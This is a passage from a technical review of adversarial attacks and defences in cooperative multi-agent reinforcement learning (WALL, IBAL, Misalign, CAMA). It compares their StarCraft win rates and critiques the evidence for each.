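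With the other two mixers, VDN and QPLEX, WALL's mean win rates under the Wolfpack attack were 91.0% and 92.6%. RAP came second, with 65.0% and 61.4%. (The preprint gives RAP's mean for QPLEX as 56.3%, but RAP's results for the six maps average 61.4%.) Across the three mixers, six maps and three attacks, WALL had the highest win rate in 51 of 54 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were with VDN on the 3m map, where teams trained on random attacks won more often against random attacks and ROMANCE teams won more often against EGA.

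The means hide large differences between maps. This table shows the QMIX teams under the Wolfpack attack.

| Map | No defence | Best of the other defences | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 31.0% | 57.4% (random attack) | 90.8% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 84.4% | 98.6% (ROMANCE) | 99.8% |
| 2s3z | 39.8% | 62.4% (ROMANCE) | 92.2% |
| 8m | 11.4% | 40.4% (random attack) | 83.6% |
| 1c3s5z | 59.2% | 81.2% (ROMANCE) | 98.8% |
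| MMM | 10.4% | 63.6% (random attack) | 95.0% |

WALL's results were also more consistent, varying by about 5 points or less between runs on every map. RARL's and RAP's results on MMM had standard deviations of about 37 points, so some of their teams must have coped fairly well there while others hardly coped.

On 3m, EGA and the Wolfpack attack both hit one agent at a time. ROMANCE teams, which train against EGA, won 85.8% of their battles under EGA but only 34.8% under Wolfpack, barely better than teams with no defence. WALL teams won 87.0% under EGA and 90.8% under Wolfpack. Training against EGA therefore hardly helped against Wolfpack, although training against Wolfpack did help against EGA. The number of agents hit at once can't explain this difference, but the timing of the attacks may.

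Part of WALL's lead may come from tuning. Lee and colleagues searched for the attack settings that trained the best WALL teams on each map, but ran the other defences with their authors' settings. WALL teams also trained against attacks with a larger budget than those in the tests, twice as large on most maps. Better tuning might have helped the other defences, but closing gaps of 30 points or more would have taken a large improvement.

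Guarding against rare failures often makes a team play worse when nothing goes wrong. Teams trained with WALL show no such drop, winning 99.4% of games when nobody attacks. However, these maps may be too easy to reveal one, because a team can play more cautiously on them and still win.

### What the trained teams do differently

Lee and colleagues illustrate the change with one battle on each of three maps. In each battle, the attacker disrupts the same helpers as in its battle against an undefended team, but the WALL team wins.

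On 2s3z, the agents not under attack back up and protect those that are. On 8m, the free Marines spread out into a taller line, which divides the enemy's fire, and the healthier ones move forward to shield the victim, which survives this time. On MMM, where the attacker has disrupted the medic, other units move in front of the victim and concentrate their fire on the enemies shooting at it.

The victim therefore gets help from agents the attacker has left alone. Some are always available, because each attack leaves at least half of the victim's team-mates free. A team in which only two members know how to rescue a third is easy to disable, but if every member knows how, the attacker would have to disrupt more agents than the rules allow.

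It is less clear why the attacker chose the same helpers against the WALL teams. Those teams had learned a new way of helping, so an attacker that predicted it correctly would have targeted the new helpers. Either the attacker based its predictions on a different team's values, or the ranking by KL divergence failed to identify the new helpers. A harder test would let the attacker watch the WALL team's battles, record which agents help, and disrupt them.

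The battle on MMM suggests that WALL may also succeed because its teams fight more safely. The WALL team finished that battle under attack with more units alive than the undefended team had after a battle without an attack. A wide line that divides enemy fire is useful whether or not an attacker interferes, and a team that loses fewer units can better withstand the failure of some of them. This would help to explain why WALL also copes with EGA and random attacks, which don't target helpers. Both kinds of team win about 99% of undisturbed battles, so win rates can't show whether WALL teams fight more safely, but counting the surviving units over many battles could.

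### Which attacks make the best training

On 8m and MMM, Lee and colleagues also trained WALL teams under the altered versions of the attack and tested them all under the standard attack. They show the results in charts and describe the ranking in words.

Training against the three less damaging versions of the attack (nearest agents, random steps, and random agents and steps) produced less robust teams than training against the standard attack, and the gap was largest with the fully random version. Every version gives the team practice with several failing agents at once, so that practice can't be the only source of WALL's advantage.

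Attacks on the most damaging victim were slightly stronger in some cases than attacks on a random victim, but teams that trained against them were less robust. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of random selection, which makes every unit a victim at some point. If the most damaging victim on MMM is usually the medic, for example, a team that trains only against attacks on that victim gets plenty of practice at fighting without a medic and very little at covering for a Marauder.

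The settings of the attack follow a similar pattern:

| Setting | Best for training on 8m | Best for training on MMM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers under attack ($m$) | 3 | 4 |
| Wolfpack attacks per battle ($K_{WP}$) | 2 | 4 |
| Steps against the helpers ($t_{WP}$) | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature ($T$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the attacker disrupts too few helpers or attacks too few times per battle, the team gets too little practice at losing its help, but too much of either makes learning deteriorate. On 8m, learning deteriorated when the attacker disrupted four helpers instead of three, and also when it attacked too many times per battle. On MMM, four attacks per battle gave the best result, but Lee and colleagues tried no more than four, so the best number could be higher.

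An attack can be too severe to learn from because training works by comparing outcomes. In these battles, a kill is worth 10 points and a victory 200. A team that loses whatever it does never earns the 200 points, and a clever rescue may earn little more than a useless one, so the agents have little basis for learning which response was better.

Temperature again affects how varied the attacks are. A team trained at a low temperature isn't ready for attacks outside a few critical moments, while a team trained at a high temperature spends much of its practice on attacks that do little harm.

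The strongest attack is therefore not always the best one to train against. Stronger attacks helped when their strength came from better choices of which helpers to hit and when, but not when it made the attacks too similar or too hard to survive. The main comparison weakly supports this. Random attacks did less damage than EGA to undefended QMIX teams, yet teams trained under random attacks won 63.5% of their battles against Wolfpack, compared with 59.1% for the ROMANCE teams. The order was the same with VDN but not with QPLEX, so it may be due to chance.

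All these tests use the standard Wolfpack attack, which gives an advantage to teams whose training resembled it. On 8m, for example, the test attack hit three helpers, which favoured teams that had trained against attacks on three helpers over teams that had trained against attacks on one. This can't explain all the results, because the best training on 8m used two attacks per battle while the test used one. But teams would have to be tested against a different attack to show that training with a random victim, or a temperature of 0.5, makes them more robust in general.

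### Practised attacks and new ones

The same objection applies to WALL's main result. Its team trained against the Wolfpack attacker for 3 million steps, so it should do well against that attacker, whereas the other defences had not been trained against it at all.

Lee and colleagues took one precaution against this by using separate random seeds for the attackers in the tests. A new seed changes what an attacker learns, such as its forecasts, but not the rules it follows. The WALL teams therefore can't have memorised one attacker's habits, but they may still have learned the routine that all Wolfpack attackers share.

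The results against EGA and random attacks are better evidence, because WALL teams had not trained against either. Compared with plain QMIX, WALL removed 89% of the defeats under Wolfpack, 81% under the random attack and 79% under EGA, so most of the benefit carried over to the attacks it had not trained against. ROMANCE removed 59% of the defeats under EGA, which it had trained against, and only 33% under Wolfpack.

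WALL teams still show some sign of specialising against Wolfpack, the attack they trained against. Wolfpack did more damage than EGA to undefended QMIX teams on five of the six maps, but EGA did more damage to WALL teams on every map except 8m. On MMM, WALL teams won 94.2% of their battles under EGA and 95.0% under Wolfpack, though Wolfpack can change more than three times as many actions. The differences on single maps are small enough to be chance, but they are what one would expect if WALL teams handle Wolfpack a little better than its strength alone would suggest.

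All three attacks also have a lot in common. Each replaces agents' actions and is limited to four or eight time steps in a battle. None falsifies what an agent sees and, unlike AdapAM, none lasts the whole battle. The tests therefore don't show how WALL would do against an attacker that works by other means or has a different aim. In 2026, Lee, Kang and colleagues presented such an attacker, and WALL did not withstand it.

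### Attackers that are harder to predict

Adversarial training with stochastic adversary (ATSA), another defence from the same conference, makes unpredictability part of the attacker's goal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present it in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*. They train the team alongside an attacker whose "director" selects how the agents' behaviour should go wrong and whose "generator" searches for false observations that make them behave that way.

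The director tries to lower the team's reward and, at the same time, to keep its own choices varied. In the usual notation for this kind of learning, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E} \sum_t \gamma^t \left[ -r_t + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. Suppose one disturbance would cost the team 5 points and another 4. An attacker that cares only about damage always uses the first. With $\alpha = 1$, the director would use the first about 73% of the time and the second 27%, so the team has to prepare for both.

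WALL varies its attacks through the random choice of victim and a temperature that Lee and colleagues set by trial and error, while ATSA's attacker learns to produce varied attacks. Both approaches reflect the view that a team shouldn't train only against the single worst attack. Zhou and colleagues start from the same concern, that existing defences overfit to the disturbances they train on.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the director's policy converges to a global optimum, which gives the best attacker by their measure, whereas WALL's convergence argument concerns the team's response to a given attacker. Neither result covers other kinds of attacker.

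In StarCraft II battles and simulated driving, ATSA outperformed earlier defences against various disturbances of the agents' observations and kept its performance when there were none. These results don't show whether ATSA is better or worse than WALL, because the WALL tests replace agents' actions instead. A team that has learned to handle false observations may not know how to respond when a team-mate takes the wrong action.

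*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* addresses the limit of WALL's convergence argument more directly, because it assumes that the agents don't know what the attacker wants. It sorts a continuous range of attackers with different aims into a limited number of types, according to how well a reference team does against each. It seeks an equilibrium in which the agents respond as well as they can, given their beliefs about the attacker's type. In the example with two formations, such a team would consider how likely it was to meet A or B before it chose. How well this works must depend on whether the types include the attacker the team eventually faces.

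### From simulated battles to drones and robots

UNIST, the South Korean university where Lee and colleagues developed WALL, presents it as a step towards more reliable drones, robot swarms and factory automation. Its announcement also says WALL-trained agents are remarkably resilient under "communication delays and sensor inaccuracies".

The experiments in the February 2025 preprint don't test either condition. They all use SMAC, where the agents send each other no messages that could arrive late. The attacks replace actions and leave observations correct, so no agent has to act on a faulty reading. A faulty sensor may lead a robot to do the wrong thing, and its team-mates would then face a problem much like the one that WALL teams practise, but the robot itself would face a different problem because it would keep relying on the sensor's readings.

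Real faults also tend to last longer than a Wolfpack attack. A broken sensor stays broken until someone repairs it, while each attacked agent regains control of its actions after at most three steps, unless a second attack hits it. Robots also have problems that StarCraft units don't, such as slow motors, collisions and batteries that run down. Li and colleagues showed with ten wheeled robots that an attack learned in simulation can work on physical machines. A comparable trial for WALL would train the robots in simulation, disable one of them and then the neighbours that move to replace it, and test whether the rest still finish the task.

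## 2025 and 2026: attacks on what agents know of each other, and the retest of WALL

The Wolfpack attack stops the helpers from responding after they have seen that the victim is in trouble. An attacker can also act earlier, by changing what the agents know of each other or of the battle. Two groups of researchers developed attacks of this kind in 2025 and 2026. The group from the laboratory that built WALL also retested it. Teams using WALL still won about 92% of their battles under the Wolfpack attack, but only 14% under that group's new attack.

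### Making agents disagree about the battle

StarCraft units do more damage when several of them shoot the weakest enemy until it dies, so they need to agree on which enemy is weakest. In August 2025, Andam and colleagues presented an attack on this agreement. Their attacker reads and alters the agents' observations, and otherwise knows only how many agents there are and the size and range of their observations. It has no access to the agents' actions, rewards or parameters, or to the game they trained in.

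Agents in the same battle see many of the same things, so each agent's observation is partly predictable from the others'. The attacker records some observations and trains a neural network $f$ to make this prediction. The average error over the $n$ agents is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(o^{-i}) - o^i \rVert^2$$

where $o^{-i}$ stands for everyone's observations except agent $i$'s. During the attack, the attacker shifts each observed number by at most $\epsilon$ and looks for the shifts that make this error largest. It takes ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the error. Andam and colleagues call this the Misalign attack.

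The attack searches for any disagreement between the agents' observations, even disagreement that changes nobody's decision. Suppose two Marines, who each shoot the weaker enemy, both see enemy A with 40% health and enemy B with 45%, and the attacker can shift each reading by 10 points. If it raises A and lowers B for the first Marine, that Marine sees 50% and 35% and shoots B. If it does the opposite for the second, that Marine sees 30% and 55% and shoots A. But the attacker could instead raise both readings for the first Marine and lower both for the second. The two observations would differ just as much, yet both Marines would still shoot A.

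The second attacker in the paper can alter observations but not read them, so it can't calculate a prediction error. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation. The patterns are rows of a Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows are at right angles. For observations of four numbers, three agents could receive these shifts:

$$(+\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon, +\epsilon), \quad (+\epsilon, -\epsilon, +\epsilon, -\epsilon), \quad (+\epsilon, +\epsilon, -\epsilon, -\epsilon)$$

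The attacker pushes every agent as far as the limit allows, each in a direction orthogonal to all the others.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. Ten are versions of level-based foraging, in which agents gather food together on a grid. Six are set in a warehouse where robots fetch shelves, and six are StarCraft battles. Most of the teams trained with MAPPO, a method that adjusts the agents' policies directly and has no mixer. The researchers compared the two attacks with random noise, a white-box attack, and an imitation attack, which learns a copy of the agents from records of what they saw and did.

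In six of the ten foraging tasks, one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack, which needs more information. On five of the six StarCraft maps, the Misalign attack did more damage than the imitation attack at many settings of $\epsilon$, and on two of those maps it came very close to the white-box attack. Observations from 1,000 time steps were enough to train the network. Where the attack didn't stop a team from finishing, it could still slow the team down. In one foraging task, the strongest attack made episodes almost four times as long.

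The Hadamard attack beat random noise in the warehouse but did little better than noise on three of the six StarCraft maps. One reason may be that long random patterns of plus and minus signs are already nearly at right angles to each other. Each agent observes 105 numbers on the map 10m_vs_11m, and two random patterns of that length typically have a correlation of only about 0.1. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warehouse observations are about as long.

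An attacker may want to disturb only some of the agents, to avoid detection. The Misalign attacker then picks those whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', on the assumption that they see what most of the team also sees. The attack stayed strong as long as it hit at least half of the team. Andam and colleagues also used this ranking to choose targets for the Hadamard attack. Compared with choosing targets at random, the ranking lowered the team's score by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 points in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks. The largest extra drop was 57.7 points, in a foraging task where all three agents must act together to collect food and the attacker disturbed two of them. In some settings, however, random choice did more damage.

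An agent ranks high if it shares its view with the others, whether or not it would help them, so the ranking doesn't identify a victim and its helpers. The experiments measure scores and episode lengths, not how often agents pick different targets, so it is also uncertain how much of the damage comes from disagreement. Teams failed sooner in the foraging tasks that need every agent at once, which fits the disagreement explanation, but in those tasks one confused agent spoils the result even if the others agree. None of the teams had trained against attacks, so the results don't show how WALL would perform.

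### Splitting the team in two

The interaction-breaking attack, which Lee, Kang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, targets the links between agents more directly. The attacker randomly divides the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and tries to remove one group's influence on the other. In their plain-language summary, Lee, Kang and colleagues contrast this with attacks that only make agents choose bad actions.

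They measure influence by mutual information, as Li and colleagues did in 2023, but here the attacker wants to reduce influence rather than increase it. The mutual information $I(X; Y \mid Z)$ is how much knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ when $Z$ is known. Suppose each of two Marines shoots enemy A half the time and enemy B the other half. If they always shoot the same enemy, knowing one Marine's choice removes all uncertainty about the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they agree three times in four, it is 0.19 bits, and if they choose independently, it is zero.

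The influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ is the information that $G_2$'s current actions give about $G_1$'s current actions and next observations. It splits into two parts:

$$I(\mathbf{o}^{G_1}_{t+1}, \mathbf{a}^{G_1}_t;\, \mathbf{a}^{G_2}_t \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t) = \underbrace{I(\mathbf{o}^{G_1}_{t+1};\, \mathbf{a}^{G_2}_t \mid \mathbf{a}^{G_1}_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{observation part}} + \underbrace{I(\mathbf{a}^{G_1}_t;\, \mathbf{a}^{G_2}_t \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{action part}}$$

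Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}_t$ is the history of all the agents. The observation part is large if $G_1$ sees what $G_2$ does, for example when a unit from $G_2$ walks into view. The action part is large if the two groups' actions are strongly correlated. The attacker reduces the first by hiding parts of the observations and the second by replacing actions.

### What the attacker hides

For each number $d$ in agent $i$'s observation, the attacker estimates how much it reveals about the actions of the agents in the other group:

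$$\sum_{j \in G_2} I(o^i_{d,t+1};\, a^j_t \mid a^i_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)$$

It then sets the $L$ numbers with the highest scores to zero. The estimates come from a neural network that predicts an agent's next observation from its own action, one team-mate's action and the history. The attacker compares how accurate the network is when given the team-mate's true action and when given an action from some other moment. The score is high if the true action makes the prediction much more accurate. The attacker stores a score for each pair of agents, so when the groups change it only has to add up the scores for the relevant pairs.

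Lee, Kang and colleagues justify scoring the numbers one by one with an upper bound on the observation part. The proof assumes that knowing more beforehand can't increase the information that $Y$ gives about $X$, which is not true in general. If two fair coins are tossed and $X$ records whether they match, the first coin, $Y$, gives no information about $X$ by itself, but it determines $X$ once the second coin is known. The method is therefore better seen as a rule of thumb, though it seems to work. On 8m, the highest-scoring numbers were the ones that describe the other group.

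On that map, each team-mate takes up five of the 80 numbers in a Marine's observation, and $L$ is five times the size of the other group. If a Marine is alone in its group, the attacker can hide everything it sees of the other seven. The Marine can't tell hidden team-mates from dead ones, so it acts as if it were the last survivor. Lee, Kang and colleagues apply the mask to both groups, so a Marine in trouble can't see team-mates in the other group, and they can't see that it needs help.

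### Which actions the attacker forces

The second half of the attack replaces $G_1$'s actions with those that give the least information about $G_2$'s actions. Another network predicts $G_2$'s actions from the history, with or without $G_1$'s actions. The attacker tries each action available to an agent in $G_1$ and picks the one that changes this prediction least, as measured by the KL divergence.

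Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance that Marine 2 will shoot enemy A. The prediction rises to 90% if Marine 1 shoots A, a divergence of 0.37, but only to 55% if Marine 1 retreats, a divergence of 0.005, so the attacker makes Marine 1 retreat. In the illustrated battles on 8m and MMM, the attack makes the Marines fall back and the medic fly away from the units it should heal.

However, the action part of this definition is exactly zero whatever the agents do. Agents choose their actions separately, each from its own history, so once all the histories are known, one group's actions give no further information about the other's. Two Marines that shoot the same wounded enemy do so because both have seen it, and their histories already include that. The network's estimates can still differ from zero because the network does not extract everything from the histories, so another agent's action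 remains a useful hint. The attack therefore picks actions that are uninformative according to its own model, which in practice seems to mean withdrawing from the fight.

### Why ordinary training still works

The team now faces interference at two points. The observation attacker $f_{adv}$ changes what the agents see, the agents choose actions with their policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the action attacker $\pi_{adv}$ may replace those actions before the game carries them out. Lee, Kang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pair of attackers, there is an ordinary Dec-POMDP in which every policy has the same value as it has under attack:

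$$\tilde{V}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s) = V_{\pi_{adv} \circ \boldsymbol{\pi} \circ f_{adv}}(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \boldsymbol{\pi} \text{ and state } s$$

The left side is the expected reward in the new game, and the right side is the expected reward in the old game with both attackers active. In the new game, the agents observe the altered observations directly, and the state includes the actions the game carried out. In the proof, each value equals the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Both sides then satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution.

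This extends Yuan and colleagues' argument about replaced actions to false observations. It lets a team train with QMIX or a similar method as if nobody were attacking. As with WALL, the theorem assumes a fixed attacker, but the attacker's estimates keep changing during training.

### Training with random groups

Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL) trains a team under this attack. At the start of each battle, the algorithm draws the size of $G_1$ at random between zero and a maximum $K$, which is at most half the team, and then draws its members. ($K$ is a group size here, not the attack budget.) The mask applies at every step. The action attack applies at each step with a probability $P_{act}$, drawn for each battle from the range between $1/K$ and a limit $P_{max}$. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, the limit rises:

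$$P_{max} \leftarrow \min(1,\; 1.1 \, P_{max})$$

On 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM, $K$ is 4 and the limit starts at 0.25, so it takes 15 such rises to reach 1. The team first learns to cope with occasional forced retreats and then with constant ones. On the three smaller maps $K$ is 1, so the minimum probability is already 1 and the schedule has no effect. About half of the training battles there have no attack, and in the other half the attacker controls one agent from start to finish.

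Unlike Wolfpack's, IBAL's attacker doesn't try to predict which agents will help, so over many battles every agent loses contact with every other one at some point. Lee, Kang and colleagues describe how the trained teams adapt. On 8m, when the attack exposes a Marine, a healthier one moves up to hold the line. On MMM, when the attacker drives the medic away, weakened units walk to it, get healed and return to the fight.

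Leaving out any part of the attack during training made the 8m team less robust, especially when that part was the mask or the forced actions. Making the attack too strong also hurt training. A maximum group size of 1 produced better teams on 2s3z than larger maximums did, and hiding too many numbers made learning worse on both maps tested. Lee, Hwang and colleagues had found the same pattern when they tuned the Wolfpack attack for training.

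### WALL under the new attack

Lee, Kang and colleagues retrained all the defences for 10 million time steps instead of 3 million and tested them on the same six maps. The table gives the win rates of plain QMIX, WALL and IBAL teams under the Wolfpack attack (W) and the interaction-breaking attack (IB).

| Map | QMIX, W | QMIX, IB | WALL, W | WALL, IB | IBAL, W | IBAL, IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
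| 3m | 38.8% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 70.1% | 78.3% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 66.7% | 6.2% | 98.8% | 26.2% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| 2s3z | 39.2% | 3.1% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| 8m | 14.6% | 7.3% | 85.5% | 13.5% | 79.0% | 88.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 52.7% | 18.8% | 95.8% | 18.8% | 98.9% | 91.3% |
| MMM | 29.5% | 0.0% | 95.6% | 13.5% | 84.4% | 88.7% |
| Mean | 40.3% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 14.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |

WALL's earlier results under Wolfpack held up. But against the new attack, WALL training added only about 8 percentage points on average, and nothing on 3m and 1c3s5z. None of the other earlier defences did better than WALL. ROMANCE came closest, with a mean of 13.5%.

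IBAL teams won 86% of their battles under the Wolfpack attack, though they had not trained against it. WALL teams did better under Wolfpack on four of the six maps, by 6 to 13 points. Each defence therefore does better than the other against its own attack on most maps, but only IBAL's training carried over to the other attack, since WALL's did not help against the interaction-breaking attack.

The two defences had much closer win rates under attacks that neither had trained against. Under EGA, IBAL teams won 93.5% on average and WALL teams 91.7%. Under random disturbances of observations and actions, the figures were 89% and 85%. WALL is therefore not fragile in general, although it and the other defences fail against the attack discussed earlier.

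The paper reports averages over five runs, but many of its figures fit three runs of 32 battles. For example, one win in 96 battles would give the reported result of 1.0% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This makes differences of a few points unreliable but matters little for a gap of 70 points.

*Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, from another laboratory, at KTH in Stockholm, had given reasons to expect such a failure. It lists three weaknesses of training against a single worst-case attacker. Real attackers and faults may not aim to minimise the team's reward. The training may settle on an attacker that is only the worst among similar ones. The agents may also overfit to that attacker's behaviour and fail to recognise a different one. WALL varies its attacker's victims and timing, but all its attacks follow one routine.

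### How strong the new attack is

WALL's 92% and 14% are harder to compare because the two attacks are not equally strong. In the original tests, Lee, Hwang and colleagues allowed Wolfpack four or eight attack steps per battle. The interaction-breaking attack has no such limit. It hides observations at every step and replaces actions with a probability of $1/K$, which Lee, Kang and colleagues describe as attacking one agent on average.

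In a 25-step battle on 3m, the interaction-breaking attacker controls one of the three Marines throughout and replaces about 25 actions, while Wolfpack can replace four. In a battle of the same length on MMM, Wolfpack can replace up to 26 actions, about as many as the interaction-breaking attacker. But the interaction-breaking attacker also hides team-mates from the agents throughout the battle, while Wolfpack hides nothing.

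To compare attacks on one scale, the KTH paper defines an attack's severity as the drop it causes in a fixed reference team's reward, divided by the largest drop that any attack on the same victim could cause. By a rough version of this measure, with plain QMIX as the reference team, the interaction-breaking attack is far more severe than Wolfpack, because it cuts the win rate to 6% and Wolfpack cuts it only to 40%. A fairer test of WALL would weaken the interaction-breaking attack until plain QMIX teams won about 40% of their battles against it, as they do against Wolfpack.

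This also makes it less surprising that IBAL copes with Wolfpack. A team that can manage without one member for a whole battle should be able to do so for four steps.

### Units that are missing altogether

In a further test, Lee, Kang and colleagues made one random unit stand still and do nothing for the whole battle, and did not tamper with the others. The test involves neither type of attacker, so it does not favour one attack's routine over the other's.

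| Map | QMIX | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 5.2% | 37.5% | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 0.0% | 7.3% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 13.3% | 25.4% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 80.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| MMM | 51.0% | 77.1% | 92.7% |

These results help to explain WALL's failure. On the first four maps, WALL teams won 18% of their battles on average with a disabled unit and 13% under the interaction-breaking attack. Losing one unit for the whole battle was nearly as bad as the full attack, with its hidden observations and carefully chosen actions. WALL teams had practised covering for agents that recover after a few steps, but they seem to have learned little about fighting a whole battle without one of their agents.

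On the two largest maps, by contrast, WALL teams won about 79% of their battles with one unit disabled but only 16% under the interaction-breaking attack. This gap is the best evidence that cutting the links between agents matters, but it isn't conclusive, because on these maps the attack can also force four agents to retreat at the same moment. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing WALL teams with the mask alone and with the forced actions alone.

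With one unit disabled, IBAL teams won far more often than WALL teams on every map, though they won only a quarter of their battles on 3m, where two Marines have to beat three. With two units disabled, IBAL teams won 71% of battles on 1c3s5z and 58% on MMM, while WALL teams won 50% and 27%. No team could win on the smaller maps with two units disabled. In an illustrated battle on MMM with the medic disabled, the weakened units fall back, the healthier ones hold the front, and some of them attack the enemy's medic.

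This test still favours IBAL somewhat, because its agents train with half their team-mates hidden and so get used to fighting as if those team-mates were gone. Lee, Kang and colleagues also chose IBAL's main settings partly from tests on 2s3z and 8m in which one unit was disabled, and the other defences had no such tuning. The gaps of more than 60 points on these two maps are probably too large for tuning alone to explain, but they may exaggerate IBAL's lead.

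Lee, Kang and colleagues also started battles with weakened units. When all units on the team began with 15% less health, IBAL teams won most often on every map, but with smaller leads. At 20% less, the win rates of nearly every team collapsed on the two maps with only Marines. IBAL teams won 20% of battles on 8m and under 2% on 3m. This collapse comes partly from the rules of the game. A Marine has 45 points of health and loses 6 with each shot from an enemy Marine, so it normally dies at the eighth shot. With 10% or 15% less health it dies at the seventh, and with 20% less at the sixth.

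### Other games and another way of training

Lee, Kang and colleagues repeated the tests on SMACv2, which varies the units and their starting positions from battle to battle, and on level-based foraging. They also trained SMAC teams with MAPPO instead of QMIX. The table gives win rates (success rates for foraging) with no attack and under the interaction-breaking attack.

| Setting | Plain team | IBAL team |
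|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, Terran, 5 against 5 | 60.9% → 10.9% | 78.1% → 48.8% |
| SMACv2, Zerg, 5 against 5 | 45.3% → 11.3% | 51.6% → 33.1% |
| SMACv2, Protoss, 5 against 5 | 54.7% → 5.4% | 77.2% → 50.4% |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 80% → 48% | 83% → 70% |
| Foraging, 10 agents | 97% → 56% | 96% → 95% |
| Foraging, 15 agents | 96% → 54% | 99% → 96% |
| MAPPO, 3s_vs_3z | 98.0% → 4.7% | 98.5% → 97.4% |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 97.9% → 11.3% | 100% → 95.3% |
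| MAPPO, 8m | 98.5% → 4.7% | 98.3% → 95.0% |

IBAL gave the least protection on SMACv2, where its teams lost between a third and two fifths of their unattacked win rate. On a map that never changes, a team can learn a formation that works even if its agents can't see each other. When units and positions vary, as on SMACv2, each agent depends more on seeing the others, so the mask should do more harm. IBAL teams also won more often than plain teams on SMACv2 when nobody attacked, so the training seems to have helped them handle unexpected situations that no attacker caused.

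The MAPPO results show that the attack does not depend on QMIX or on any learned values. Unlike Wolfpack, the interaction-breaking attacker needs only records of what the agents saw and did, plus control over their observations and actions. None of these three comparisons includes WALL, so the evidence that WALL fails covers only QMIX teams on the six SMAC maps.

### Do value-minimising attacks aim badly?

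Lee, Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the attacks to how Wolfpack and EGA choose wrong actions. Both pick the action with the lowest learned value. QMIX's mixer, whose output can only rise with each individual value, may estimate the value of poor actions unreliably, so the attacker could be choosing actions based on estimation errors. In the illustrated battles on 8m and MMM, value-minimising actions make a unit move back and forth, while the interaction-breaking attack makes it retreat steadily.

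The first part of this argument is sound and matches Lin and colleagues' warning from 2020. Their experiment on 2s3z also fits, because choosing the Stalker's lowest-valued action did only slightly more harm than choosing an action at random.

Such attacks can still do serious damage, because a unit that moves back and forth isn't shooting, healing or shielding anyone. In the retest, Wolfpack reduced the win rate of plain QMIX teams from about 97% to 40% with only a few attack steps. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the Stalker that took its lowest-valued action throughout the battle left a QMIX team with a win rate of 1%. The interaction-breaking attack left QMIX teams with 3% on the same map. The victims and training runs differ, but a value-minimising attack that never stops appears to be about as destructive to an undefended team as the interaction-breaking attack. Much of the latter's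 extra damage may therefore come from its duration.

In the 2025 results, Wolfpack lowered the win rate of QMIX teams by 39 points more than the random attack did. The difference was 34 points for VDN and 29 for QPLEX. If QMIX's mixer were the main problem, the difference should have been larger for QPLEX than for QMIX, because QPLEX's mixer can represent a wider range of rewards. The results are therefore evidence against that explanation, but weak evidence, since QPLEX teams had fewer wins left to lose.

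The diagnosis may explain more about training than about damage. If value-minimising attacks produce aimless movement, a team that trains against them learns to cover for a unit that wanders near the front. It may never train with a unit that leaves the battle, or have to act without knowing where its team-mates are. Lee, Kang and colleagues did not run a direct test, in which both attackers would get the same agents and the same time steps and differ only in how they choose actions.

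### Who ran the tests, and what IBAL costs

The same laboratory at UNIST made WALL and IBAL, and Sunwoo Lee is the first author of both papers. The researchers therefore knew how to train WALL properly, and they reproduced its earlier results. But they also designed the new attack and chose its strength, the maps and the settings for the defence that beat it. They released their code, so others can repeat the comparison.

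Lee, Kang and colleagues name two limits of IBAL. It adds settings that a designer has to choose, mainly the maximum group size and the number of observed values to hide, and the best choice differs between maps. It also needs extra computation to estimate mutual information, though the increase is modest. On one graphics card, training took an average of 56 hours for IBAL, 47 for plain QMIX and 100 for WALL, which also has to train its forecasting networks.

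## 2025 and 2026: several compromised agents acting together, in games and in teams of language models

A Wolfpack attacker disrupts a victim and its helpers for a few steps, then lets them act normally again. An attacker can instead control several team members for a whole task, and then it doesn't have to predict who will help or when. In both cases, the healthy agents lose the support they would need to correct an error. In a battle they can't make up for so many missing units, and in a vote they can lose their majority.

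### Attackers that pool what they see

In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of two, three or four units in a StarCraft team. The attacker trains these units to harm the team. The other units keep the policy they learned beforehand with MAPPO, and the attacker does not tamper with their observations or actions. The attack extends adversarial minority influence, a 2023 attack that controls a single agent, to several agents at once.

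In the main version of the attack, a transformer combines the observations of all the malicious units into a shared summary at each step, and each unit acts on this summary and its own observation. If one malicious Marine can see the enemy coming and another can't, the second can use the summary to desert just as the fighting starts, too.

Niu and colleagues measure the damage $D$ as the team's expected reward without an attack minus its expected reward under attack. They proved that pooling observations can't reduce the damage the attackers are able to do:

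$$D_{pooled} \ge D_{separate}$$

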